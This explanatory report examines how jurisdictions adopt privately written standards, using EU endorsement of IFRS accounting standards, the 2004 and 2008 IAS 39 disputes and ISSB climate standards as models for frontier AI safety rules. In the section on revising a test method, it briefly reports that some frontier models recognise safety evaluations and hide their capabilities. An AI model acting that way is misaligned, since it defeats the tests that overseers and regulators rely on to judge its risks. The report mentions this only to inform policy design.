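# Private Standard-Setters and Government Endorsement of AI Safety Standards

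## How the law can adopt a standard written by a private body

Many technical rules that companies must obey began outside government. Accountants or engineers agree on a text, and a government later gives it legal force. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes the accounting rules that companies on EU stock markets follow, and a non-governmental body writes the reliability rules for the American power grid. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to refer to outside standards in their laws on the most capable AI models, but they have much less to adopt so far. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of safety policy.

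A standard is a written specification of how to do, measure or report something. It is not binding by itself, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) includes this in its definition of a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A private standard-setter is a body outside government that writes standards. A jurisdiction endorses such a standard when it gives all or part of it legal effect. Here, a jurisdiction is any state, group of states or part of a state that can make and enforce law, such as Japan, the EU or California.

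A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a more precise test than "most capable", so they use thresholds based on computing power, revenue, spending or capability. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

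Most of these firms publish a safety framework, their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which a firm can rewrite when it likes. For example, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its framework without consulting government bodies or outside safety researchers, and that observers called the revision a significant weakening.

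### Writing, giving force, checking

A standard must be written, given legal force and enforced, often by different bodies. In EU accounting, a private board writes the standards, the European Commission gives them legal force and the member states enforce them. In the US, an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation both writes and enforces the rules for its member stockbrokers, under a public supervisor.

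The checker can also be an independent verifier, an outside organisation that judges whether a developer's safety measures meet a stated requirement. Whoever checks compliance needs enforcement capacity, meaning the powers, staff, expertise, access and penalties to detect and correct breaches. Without it, even a standard with full legal force can have little effect.

### The routes into law

Suppose a private body publishes a standard that requires developers to use method M to test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Writing M would be hard. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so a test has to define how much variation is acceptable and still give independent laboratories similar results. Even if the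 body manages this, a developer can ignore M when it is published without breaking any law. What happens after that depends on the route a jurisdiction picks, and the routes below are ordered roughly from the most state control to the least.

The EU uses case-by-case endorsement for accounting standards. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002), the Commission decides on each standard separately, with the help of a committee. It may adopt a standard only if the resulting accounts give a true and fair view, the standard serves "the European public good", and the information is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. It then publishes the whole text as EU law. Officials would likewise compare M with criteria fixed in advance and, if it met them, publish its whole text as law. Only the private body could rewrite M, but officials could refuse it or leave out a passage (a carve-out),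 such as an exemption for models that a company uses only internally. Once M was adopted, a developer that released a model without running M would break the law and face whatever penalty the jurisdiction had set.

With supervisor approval, the state first recognises a private body and then reviews each of its rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a securities body files every proposed rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the change if it is consistent with securities law and disapprove it otherwise. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the change counts as approved. The SEC can also add to the body's rules or delete from them on its own initiative. That is more power over the wording than the European Commission has over an accounting standard, so the ranking is only rough. Under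 the power-grid section of the U.S. Code, by contrast, the energy regulator approves a standard or sends it back, and can order the private body to draft one on a specific matter. It must give "due weight" to that body's technical expertise and cannot write the text itself. Under either system, a developer that skipped M would answer first to the private body, which could punish it, subject to the supervisor's review.

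A legislature or agency can also cite M in a statute or regulation, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. The wording determines who controls the rule. If the regulation cites "method M, first edition", only the agency can change what binds developers, so a new edition has no legal effect unless the agency adopts it. If it cites "method M as amended from time to time", the private body changes the law whenever it changes M, and the state can reject a change only by amending its own rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in 2011 that US federal agencies must name a specific version and may not incorporate material "dynamically".

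A regulation can also take a middle course, in which the reference updates automatically but a public body screens each change. The FCA's *EU-adopted International Financial Reporting Standards*, a glossary entry by the UK's financial regulator, does this by referring to accounting standards "as adopted from time to time" by the European Commission. Under any of these wordings, a developer that ignores M breaks the regulation that cites it, provided M is written as a requirement. ACUS advised agencies to check this, since a document full of "should" imposes few obligations, however firmly a regulation cites it.

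A presumption of conformity lets a developer choose how to comply. The law sets a broad duty, such as assessing and reducing severe risks, and the authorities must presume that a developer following the standard has met that duty unless someone shows otherwise. EU product law works this way, and Article 40 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, and the presumption begins once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai say this shifts the burden of evidence, because a firm can point to a shared method instead of defending its own "line by line".

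If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission may restrict, withhold or withdraw its reference to the standard. If a private body fails to produce a suitable standard, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself under Article 41 of the EU AI Act, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. A developer does not break the law by using its own method instead of the standard's, but it has to prove that its method meets the Act's requirements.

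A safe harbour favours the developer even more, because a developer that meets M counts as compliant even if an official later decides that M was a poor test. SB 53 has a safe harbour for reporting safety incidents, though it covers federal documents rather than private standards. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow that document counts as compliant with the state's reporting duties to the extent that it follows it, but after the declaration, failing to follow the document violates state law. The Office must revoke the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

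A legislature could do the same with M. The private body would write M, and the state would decide whether to designate it. A developer that did not adopt M would still owe the ordinary duty but would not get the protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a related proposal to shield developers from some liability if they take steps such as submitting to an audit.

The loosest route is a duty to disclose. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". No government body approves or rejects M, and a developer could probably satisfy this duty by explaining that it does not use M. But SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer that writes M into its framework and then skips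 the test has broken the law. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it in court. The developer can also remove M from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that any federal law should go further and let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result.

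### When the private body revises the method

Six months later the private body finds that some models recognise M as a test and hide what they can do. (The premise is realistic, because *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that some of today's frontier models detect safety evaluations with high accuracy.) The body publishes a revised method, M2.

| Route | Version with legal effect the next day | How M2 takes over |
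|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case endorsement | M | Officials assess M2 and publish it as law |
| Supervisor approval | M | The supervisor approves M2 or, in securities law, lets its deadline pass |
| Citation of a dated version | M | The agency amends its regulation |
| Citation of the current version | M2 | At once, with no public decision |
| Presumption of conformity | M | The Commission publishes a reference to M2 |
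| Safe harbour | M, if the designation names a version | The state designates M2 |
| Disclosure | Whichever method the developer's framework names | Each developer decides for itself |

The length of the gap varies widely. On the securities timetable, the SEC normally waits at least 30 days after publishing notice of a change and can take up to 240 if it opens proceedings, although it can let an urgent change take effect immediately. An agency that has cited a dated version may need a full round of public notice and comment. ACUS found that some agencies soften this by declining to penalise firms that follow a newer version the agency judges equivalent or better. This lets a careful developer move to M2 but doesn't stop a careless one from staying with M. A safe harbour tied to a dated version is worse, because it gives the developer a reason to keep running a test known to be faulty.

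All this assumes that M2 is an improvement. But developers with seats on the drafting committee could have persuaded it to adopt a shorter and easier test. If the law cites the current version, the easier test becomes binding the next day without any public official agreeing to it. If the law cites a dated version, the old, stricter test stays in force until an agency decides otherwise. Citing a dated version therefore delays harmful revisions as well as useful ones, and a legislature has to choose its wording before it knows which kind will follow.

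### Whom the standard binds, and from when

A jurisdiction that adopts M can still exempt some firms, temporarily or permanently. Phased adoption applies the same duties to different groups at different dates, usually the largest firms first. For example, M might bind developers with revenues above $500 million from 2028 and all other frontier developers from 2030. Tiering gives the groups permanently different duties, for example by binding only the developers above $500 million and never setting a date for the rest.

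The EU's accounting regulation used phasing, based on type of listing rather than company size. Most listed companies had to start in 2005, but member states could let some wait until 2007, such as those with only debt on the market. SB 53 uses tiering. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must also publish a framework and follow it. A smaller developer takes on these extra duties only if its revenue grows. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

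A law can also postpone a duty for everybody. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of an earlier draft, describes annual third-party audits that would have started only in 2030, so that the young AI auditing industry could grow to meet demand. The final act has no audit requirement.

### Arguments for and against borrowing the rules

The usual argument for adopting private standards is that the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work outside government, and a standards body can use their expertise without giving up public control. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes the American grid system this way, as industry's technical knowledge under significant federal oversight. A second advantage is that several jurisdictions can adopt the same text. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce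 (ICC), which represents business, argues that governments that cite international standards avoid local technical requirements that raise costs, and a developer would prefer one method to a dozen. The argument that private standards are faster is weaker. A committee can revise a text without waiting for a parliament, and the ICC thinks standards can be more responsive than regulation, but it also concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI development. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that ISO and IEC, the main international bodies in the field, typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee may start sooner.

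The same expertise makes capture by industry likely, since many of the people able to write M work for the firms that M would bind. Even the ICC acknowledges that some participants use drafting to push their own policy or trade interests. Self-regulation can also stop working when an industry changes. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) argues that it was adequate while regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of American electricity production, but is failing now. Accountability is also weak, because voters cannot remove a standards committee. The EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott case that harmonised standards (those drafted at the Commission's request to support EU legislation) are part of EU law, yet private organisations write them. The environmental group ECOS found in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) that the process for writing them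 had not changed significantly. The public may also have to pay to read the rules. ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, as Fort notes, and ACUS called reasonable access perhaps the greatest challenge for agencies that cite outside texts, though some copyright owners have agreed to post free read-only copies. Free access would not be a full solution for a biological test, because a complete public description of M might help somebody build a weapon.

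## International accounting standards in the European Union

Since 2002, the EU has decided separately whether to endorse each international accounting standard, which is long enough to show how case-by-case endorsement works when the private board and the public authorities disagree. They clashed in 2004 and 2008 over how banks should value their assets and liabilities. The best-known study of the benefits expected from common standards found them mainly in countries that had changed how they enforce accounting rules.

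### Who writes the standards and who pays

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are rules for preparing company accounts, covering matters such as when a loan has lost value or what counts as profit. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), based in London, writes them. It replaced an older committee in 2001, and some of that committee's standards remain in use under the label IAS. The IASB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a private organisation that also runs a board for sustainability reporting.

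The Foundation's trustees appoint the IASB's members and check that it consults properly, but they stay out of technical questions, as David Tweedie, then the IASB's chairman, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008). No public authority oversaw the trustees at the time, which Tweedie admitted was a flaw. The remedy was a Monitoring Board of capital-market authorities, which the encyclopedia article *IFRS Foundation* dates to January 2009. Under the plan Tweedie described, the Monitoring Board could reject the trustees' candidates for new trustees and ask the trustees to deal with a concern, but it had no vote on the standards. According to the IFRS Foundation (2025), an official from Japan's financial regulator has chaired the board since August 2025.

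Funding was an early weakness. Paul Boyle, who ran the UK's Financial Reporting Council, told the same MPs that the chairman of the trustees used to ask large companies for donations, which led to accusations that donors were buying influence. The trustees were replacing this with national contributions roughly in proportion to GDP. Boyle's organisation raised Britain's share, about £700,000, through a levy on listed companies. No company paid more than about £2,000, which was too little to buy influence.

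The new funding system still has gaps. In March 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) was trying to extend contributions to "all jurisdictions using IFRS Accounting Standards", so some evidently use the standards without paying. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the Foundation's income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025, and that it returned to surplus only after cutting costs.

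### Why the EU made the standards compulsory

In 2000 EU leaders set 2005 as the deadline for a package of measures to build a single market in financial services. Investors comparing a French company with a German one needed comparable accounts, which the EU's existing accounting directives did not ensure. The EU chose to use international standards rather than write its own detailed rulebook. Regulation 1606/2002 required listed companies to apply these standards in their consolidated accounts (those covering a whole corporate group) from 2005. The legislators wanted accounts that a European company could use to list its shares anywhere in the world. Member states could extend the requirement to unlisted companies, or to the accounts of individual companies within a group.

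*IFRS accounting standards adopted by the European Union* (2025), a guide by the accounting firm EY, explains that the Commission thought it politically and legally inappropriate to delegate standard-setting "unconditionally and irrevocably" to a private organisation over which it had no influence. Each standard therefore needs endorsement. The regulation's preamble also called for the Commission, when it took positions on the IASB's work, to consider whether European companies would suffer a competitive disadvantage. This aim differs from informing investors, and the two came into conflict in 2008.

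### From the board to the Official Journal

IFRS 18, a standard on how companies lay out their financial statements, recently went through the whole procedure. The IASB issued it on 9 April 2024. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body that advises the Commission on the technical quality of new standards, delivered its advice on 5 May 2025.

The Commission then drafted a regulation and put it to the Accounting Regulatory Committee, where the member states voted on 15 September 2025. After a favourable vote, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) have three months to object. The Commission sent them the draft on 9 October, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/338 av 13. februar 2026* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. The Commission adopted the regulation on 13 February 2026 and published it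 in the Official Journal three days later. Until then, IFRS 18 had no legal force in the EU, despite EFRAG's advice and the vote. Companies must apply it from January 2027.

At each stage, the formal test is whether the standard meets three criteria in Article 3(2) of Regulation 1606/2002: it must give a true and fair view, serve the European public good and provide useful information. An accountant can apply the first and third criteria. The preamble adds that a standard can give a true and fair view without matching every provision of the older directives. Whether a standard serves the public good is a political judgement, and because the regulation does not define the term, officials can refuse a standard that experts consider sound.

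The process took 22 months, including almost 13 before EFRAG gave its advice. Such a delay would matter more for AI than it does in accounting, because a method for testing frontier models could easily be obsolete after 22 months. In accounting, companies need time to adapt their systems anyway, and the IASB had set the same starting date of January 2027 for everyone.

The Commission can also decline to start the endorsement procedure. EY notes that the Commission never started it for IFRS 14, an interim standard from 2014, because it preferred to wait for the final version.

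### The 2004 dispute over IAS 39

IAS 39 covered financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. It required companies to show derivatives at fair value, which is roughly the price informed, willing parties would agree on. Many European banks objected to how this rule affected their deposits.

Customers can withdraw money from a current account at any moment, but much of it stays for years. Banks treat this stable part, called core deposits, as long-term funding and use derivatives to manage the interest-rate risk. Suppose interest rates rise, so that a bank's derivatives lose €5 million while its low-interest deposits become worth €5 million more to it. The bank is no worse off, but its accounts show a €5 million loss because deposits repayable on demand stay in the books at face value. Hedge accounting lets a company report the offsetting gain and loss together, but IAS 39 did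 not allow it for a portfolio of core deposits.

EFRAG gave the Commission no advice on whether to endorse the amended IAS 39. Its letter to the Commission, *Adoption of the amended IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2004), reports that five members voted for endorsement on 7 July 2004 and six voted against. EFRAG needed a majority to recommend a standard and a two-thirds majority to advise against one, so neither side had enough votes.

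The five supporters argued that without IAS 39 the EU would enter 2005 with no common rules on bad loans or derivatives, and that international investors would regard European accounts as second-rate. They agreed that the treatment of core deposits needed more work, but changing it would mean recording a deposit at less than the customer could demand the next day, which raised questions well beyond banking. Most of the opponents replied that EFRAG had to judge the standard as written, and that the lack of an alternative could not make a flawed standard meet the legal criteria. They expected the hedging rules to produce artificial swings in banks' reported equity that no explanatory note could correct.

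The comment letters split largely by interest. Securities regulators and the accounting profession generally supported endorsement, as did the national standard-setters of Britain, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Opposition came mainly from banks and their associations, some insurers, and the standard-setters of France, Italy and Spain. But all eleven EFRAG members, including those who voted for IAS 39, agreed that core deposits had an economic value that the accounts left out, so it would be too simple to call this capture.

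The member states were also divided over IAS 39. IAS Plus' *Minutes of the 14 June 2004 EC Accounting Regulatory Committee* (2004) reports that fifteen governments supported the standard in June, four opposed it and six abstained. With the 2005 deadline months away, the European Commission offered three options: endorse part of the standard, exempt banks from it, or postpone it. On 19 November 2004, with the support of Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, the Commission endorsed the standard with two carve-outs.

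One carve-out removed some of the restrictions on hedge accounting, so that banks could apply it to core deposits. The other limited an option to measure any financial asset or liability at fair value. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had concerns about this option, and EU company law did not allow it for some liabilities, including a company's own debt. If a company in trouble measured its own debt at fair value, it could report a profit because the market value of that debt had fallen.

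The Commission explained its reasoning in a set of answers that Mondo Visione reprinted in *European Union* (2005). It said that the two passages were "not yet suitable for adoption" and that it had not relied on the true and fair view or the European public good. So the criteria in Article 3(2), which had divided EFRAG, did not decide the outcome. The Commission also said it could carve out only parts that were distinct and separable from the rest, and called the carve-outs "exceptional and temporary".

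The fair value carve-out ended in November 2005, when the Commission endorsed the IASB's narrower version of the fair value option. The hedging carve-out, made in 2004, was still in force at the end of 2025. *Draft Comment Letter*, a paper by EFRAG staff (Vinogradov, Bignozzi and colleagues, 2026), describes it as widely used by European banks and as the practical benchmark for many of them. The IASB proposed a replacement in December 2025, and EFRAG reports that the comment period runs until 30 November 2026. Banks have built their systems around the exception, so removing it now would impose some of the costs they complained about in 2004.

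The Commission has since gone further than deletion. In 2017 it let financial conglomerates with insurance businesses delay a newer standard on financial instruments on terms that the IASB had not offered, including extra disclosures. In 2021 it gave insurers an optional exemption from one requirement of IFRS 17, the standard on insurance contracts. EY reports that the contracts affected make up more than 70% of life insurance liabilities in the EU. A company that uses either option may not claim full compliance with IFRS as issued by the IASB. Investors can therefore see that its accounts differ from the international standard, but they are still less comparable with those of companies elsewhere.

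### The 2008 dispute over bank losses

In autumn 2008, the market value of many bonds and loans collapsed. A bank that held such assets for trading had to show them at market value and report the fall as a loss. American rules allowed companies, in rare circumstances, to move assets out of the trading category, but the IASB's rules did not. On 7 October, the EU's finance ministers asked for a quick solution, arguing that European banks should not face stricter accounting rules than American ones.

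The IASB changed its rules on 13 October without public consultation. EFRAG endorsed the change the next day, also without its usual consultation, as its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* acknowledges. The member states approved it unanimously on 15 October.

| Step | IFRS 18 | 2008 change to IAS 39 |
|---|---|---|
| IASB issues the text | 9 April 2024 | 13 October 2008 |
| EFRAG advises | 5 May 2025 | 14 October 2008 |
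| Member states vote | 15 September 2025 | 15 October 2008 |
| Commission adopts it | 13 February 2026 | 15 October 2008 |
| Companies can or must apply it from | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2008 |

The change applied retroactively from 1 July, so banks could keep most of the third quarter's losses out of their results. For example, if a bank held a bond worth €95 on 1 July and €80 at the end of September, it would normally report a loss of €15 for the quarter. Under the new rule, it could move the bond out of the trading category at its July value of €95, disclose the move, and report no loss unless it concluded that the borrower was unlikely to pay in full.

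Tweedie told the Treasury Committee that the IASB had faced "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The Commissioner responsible had announced that he had legislation ready for another carve-out, and the IASB knew he intended to remove the words restricting transfers out of the trading category. Tweedie said the Commission could not have added safeguards because it could only delete text. With those words gone, banks could have moved the bond in the example at its original price of €100, which would also have erased the earlier €5 loss, and they would not have had to disclose the transfer.

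The power to delete parts of a standard thus gave the Commission a great deal of influence over the text. Standards contain permissions with conditions attached, and someone who can delete the conditions but keep the permissions can turn a strict standard into a lax one. An AI testing standard would have the same weakness if, for example, it let developers skip a test on condition that they published their reasons. The IASB preferred to weaken the rule itself and keep some conditions. It also feared that a second European carve-out would persuade the United States to give up on adopting IFRS.

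The IASB's published explanation is milder. The IFRS Foundation's *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008) presents the change as the latest in a series of responses to the crisis and mentions the finance ministers' concern about competition, but no threat. Both accounts can be true, because the international rules did differ from the American ones. Tweedie called the ministers' argument legitimate "up to a point". He also pointed out that American companies faced tougher tests for recognising losses on the assets they moved, which the IASB had no time to copy. European banks could therefore move assets as American companies did, but under less strict tests.

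*Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39 on reclassification of financial*, a survey by the audit firm Mazars, found that eleven of twelve European banks moved assets under the new rule and so avoided €13.5 billion in losses. The haste also produced at least one drafting error. Tweedie told the MPs, "That is what happens when you do not consult."

The pressure continued after the vote. IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008) reproduces a Commission statement promising further amendments by the end of October, "by all legal means if necessary". The business magazine CFO reported that on 27 October the Commission asked the IASB for three more changes in time for the banks' annual accounts. This time the IASB held public meetings in London, the United States and Tokyo before deciding. In a 2009 statement published by IAS Plus, Tweedie said the board had acted on each issue the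 Commission had raised, though this does not necessarily mean it made the changes the Commission wanted.

Bengtsson (2011), in *Repoliticalization of accounting standard setting*, argues that the IASB had worked with relatively little political influence until the financial crisis, when the EU set out to gain control over it. That seems to understate the events of 2004, when the Commission left out parts of a finished standard. The crisis did bring a new kind of influence, since in 2008 the mere prospect of a carve-out made the IASB change the standard for every country that used it. Tweedie counted 113 such countries, some of which learned of the change only after it had happened.

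### The American alternative

In the United States, by contrast, a new accounting standard needs no separate endorsement to have legal force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises one private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), as the source of accounting rules for listed companies. The SEC can overrule the FASB, but it does not approve each standard in advance, whereas it does approve the rules of the self-regulatory organisations for stockbrokers in advance.

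This avoids the 22-month wait, and companies have only one version of each standard to follow. It also makes clear who is responsible. Tweedie told the MPs that the IASB's founders had copied the American design of an independent board under independent trustees, but with no international equivalent of the SEC above the trustees. In the United States, the SEC could intervene if something went wrong, and elected politicians appointed its members. For some years the Europeans were almost the only ones adopting IFRS, but Tweedie thought the rest of the world would not have accepted putting the European Commission above the trustees.

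The American method therefore requires a single regulator with authority over everyone the standard is for. When many jurisdictions share a standard, any one of them that could overrule the board would also control the others' rules. The Monitoring Board is a compromise in which several authorities share influence over the choice of trustees, and each jurisdiction still decides for itself whether to adopt a standard. An international AI standards body would face the same choice.

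### What enforcement added

Endorsement made the same standards law across the EU, but member states remained responsible for enforcing them. Some created new supervisory agencies or began checking accounts proactively, while others changed little. This variation let economists study how much the standards achieved on their own.

Most of this research is about liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. A common measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. If accounts are informative, traders worry less that the other party knows something they don't, so the spread should narrow.

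Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, studied over 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS. They compared changes at these companies between 2001 and 2005 with changes at companies that had not yet switched. Bid-ask spreads narrowed by 0.12 percentage points, about 6% of the median before the switch. Total trading costs also fell by 0.12 percentage points, or about 3%, and the share of days without trades fell by one percentage point, or about 4%. The amount by which a trade moves the price did not change significantly.

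The cost of raising capital appeared to rise in the year of adoption. But when measured a year earlier, to allow for investors reacting in advance, it fell by 0.26 percentage points, and company valuations rose by 7%. Daske and colleagues thought the valuation effect was too large to come from accounting standards alone.

Two of their other results raised doubts about whether the standards caused the gains. The gains appeared only in countries where enforcement was relatively strict and companies had incentives to be transparent. They were also larger for companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily before it became compulsory, even though these companies' standards barely changed in 2005. Daske and colleagues warned against attributing the gains "solely or even primarily" to IFRS, because many countries had tightened enforcement at the same time.

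Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effect of IFRS on liquidity from the effect of changes in enforcement. They asked securities regulators, academics and technical partners at the accounting firm PwC whether and when 56 countries had substantially changed enforcement between 2001 and 2009, then tracked liquidity every quarter. Companies' financial years end at different times, so two companies in the same country could start using IFRS in different quarters. With quarterly data, the researchers could therefore distinguish the effect of the new accounts from a shock that hit the whole market at once.

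Across all countries, compulsory IFRS made little difference to liquidity. The gains came from five countries that changed enforcement when they introduced the standards: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and Norway. The researchers group Norway with the EU because it follows the same capital-market rules. Liquidity in the five countries rose by 18 to 23%, saving the average company in the sample between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs. The median saving was $110,000 to $290,000.

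| Companies compared | New standards? | New enforcement? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five countries | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Rose by 18–23% |
| Other EU countries with good regulators | Yes | Not at the same time | Little or no clear gain |
| Well-regulated countries outside the EU | Yes | No | No gain |
| Companies in the five countries already using IFRS | Hardly | Yes | Rose |
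| Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | Yes, earlier | Yes, later | Rose when enforcement changed |
| Japan | No | Yes, in 2005 | Rose when enforcement changed |

The results in the second and third rows weaken the reply that good standards work wherever competent authorities apply them. Countries with strong legal systems and a record of implementing rules well presumably enforced IFRS, but without a change in enforcement their markets gained little or nothing. Japan is the most direct test, because its companies were still using other standards when enforcement changed.

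The case against IFRS is less complete than the table might suggest. To separate the effects of new standards from those of new enforcement, researchers would need data from countries with both, neither, and each one alone, and Christensen and colleagues say that no such data exist. The five countries made both changes together, so the 18 to 23% cannot be divided between them. The enforcement reforms also differed from country to country, and other reforms, such as new rules for auditors, may have contributed. Christensen and colleagues accept that enforcement may need high-quality standards to work.

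Other research is more favourable to the standards. Christensen and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and others in which share prices rose unusually during events leading up to the adoption of IFRS, which suggests that investors expected some benefit. But the regulation that introduced IFRS also obliged governments to ensure compliance, so investors could have been welcoming either the standards or their enforcement. Liquidity was also not the EU's only aim. A European company that can use the same accounts for a listing abroad benefits even if its shares are no more liquid at home.

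On balance, the study gives good reason to doubt that the change of standards alone did much for liquidity, and somewhat weaker reason to credit enforcement. This does not show that standards are unimportant, because the EU countries and Japan already had working accounting rules, so the study compares one established set of standards with another. Frontier AI, by contrast, has few settled standards for an authority to enforce.

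## Climate and sustainability disclosure standards, adopted in stages by company size

In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which runs the accounting board, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write rules on how companies report their exposure to climate change and other sustainability risks. The ISSB's starting point was closer to that of frontier AI, because large companies had published voluntary reports for years, under competing frameworks, before most governments required any. Dozens of jurisdictions have since adopted its standards, and several began with the largest companies and set later dates for the rest. Singapore has postponed those later dates, and the EU has cancelled most of the later dates in its own sustainability rules.

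### How the competing frameworks merged

By the late 2010s, companies could choose among several frameworks for reporting on climate change. *Beyond the Brussels Effect* (Gadinis and Fregoni, 2025) lists four, launched between 1997 and 2015, with different criteria for what was important and different ways of measuring it. Some companies reported under several at once, but investors still struggled to compare the results.

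Two of the four supplied most of the ISSB's content. The environmental engineer Jean Rogers launched the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) in 2011 and modelled it on the FASB, the American accounting board. For each of 77 industries, SASB listed the topics and measures most relevant to investors. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

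The IFRS Foundation asked in 2020 whether it should enter this field and received strong support. It announced the ISSB in November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, along with plans to absorb the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation, which SASB had formed that year by merging with the International Integrated Reporting Council. The ISSB built its climate standard around the TCFD's four headings and later took over the TCFD's monitoring of company reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the oldest of the four frameworks, stayed independent. It asks companies to report their effects on the economy, the environment and people, whether or not those effects matter to investors.

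The ISSB published drafts in March 2022, received over 1,300 comment letters and issued its first two standards about 15 months later, in June 2023. The EU took longer to endorse a single accounting standard, IFRS 18. Gadinis and Fregoni attribute the ISSB's speed partly to earlier work by SASB and the TCFD. A board for frontier AI standards would have much less finished text to build on.

### What the two standards require

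The first standard, IFRS S1, covers sustainability in general. A company must disclose every material risk or opportunity that could reasonably be expected to affect its value. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. To find this information, the company must consider the SASB topics for its industry but need not report on all of them.

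IFRS S2 covers climate. It would require a cement maker, for example, to explain who on its board oversees climate matters, how carbon taxes or floods could affect its business, and how well its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios. The company would also have to report its greenhouse gas emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from its own kilns, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those of suppliers and customers.

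Scope 3 emissions cause most of the difficulty. Gadinis and Fregoni cite estimates that they make up 75% of a company's emissions on average, but that only about 10% of companies measure them fully. A company depends on other firms for the data, and some are small businesses with no reporting duty of their own. IFRS S2 therefore allows estimates and requires only information available "without undue cost or effort".

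Both standards govern only what a company publishes, so it can comply fully without cutting its emissions or avoiding any risk. California's SB 53 imposes a similar disclosure duty in the part that requires developers to publish a safety framework.

### From private text to legal duty

The standards took effect for reporting periods from January 2024, but only where a jurisdiction adopts them. In July 2023, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, took the first step towards adoption by endorsing the standards and calling on its 130 member jurisdictions to use them. Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards* notes that these members regulate more than 95% of the world's financial markets. IOSCO's endorsement was only a recommendation, unlike the European Commission's endorsement of an accounting standard, but it came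 from the regulators who would write the rules in many countries. In late 2024, IOSCO set up a network to help members adopt the standards.

Each jurisdiction then decides how to adopt the standards. Bangladesh adopted both in 2026. Australia wrote local versions of both but made only the climate standard compulsory (Galic, *Australia's Uptake Of ISSB*, 2026). Singapore's draft national standards do the same, and copy the climate-related parts of S1 into the compulsory standard so that companies need only one document (Linklaters, *ESG Quick Guide*, 2026). Japan divided S1 into two standards. Gadinis and Fregoni expect China to go beyond the ISSB's text and require some reporting on how companies affect society and the environment.

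Local changes to the ISSB's standards are routine, whereas the Commission called its carve-outs in EU accounting exceptional. These changes add costs for a company that reports in several countries. The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026) describes a remedy, called passporting, that regulators from the adopting jurisdictions are discussing. Under passporting, a jurisdiction would let foreign companies, or their local subsidiaries, comply by following the ISSB's original text.

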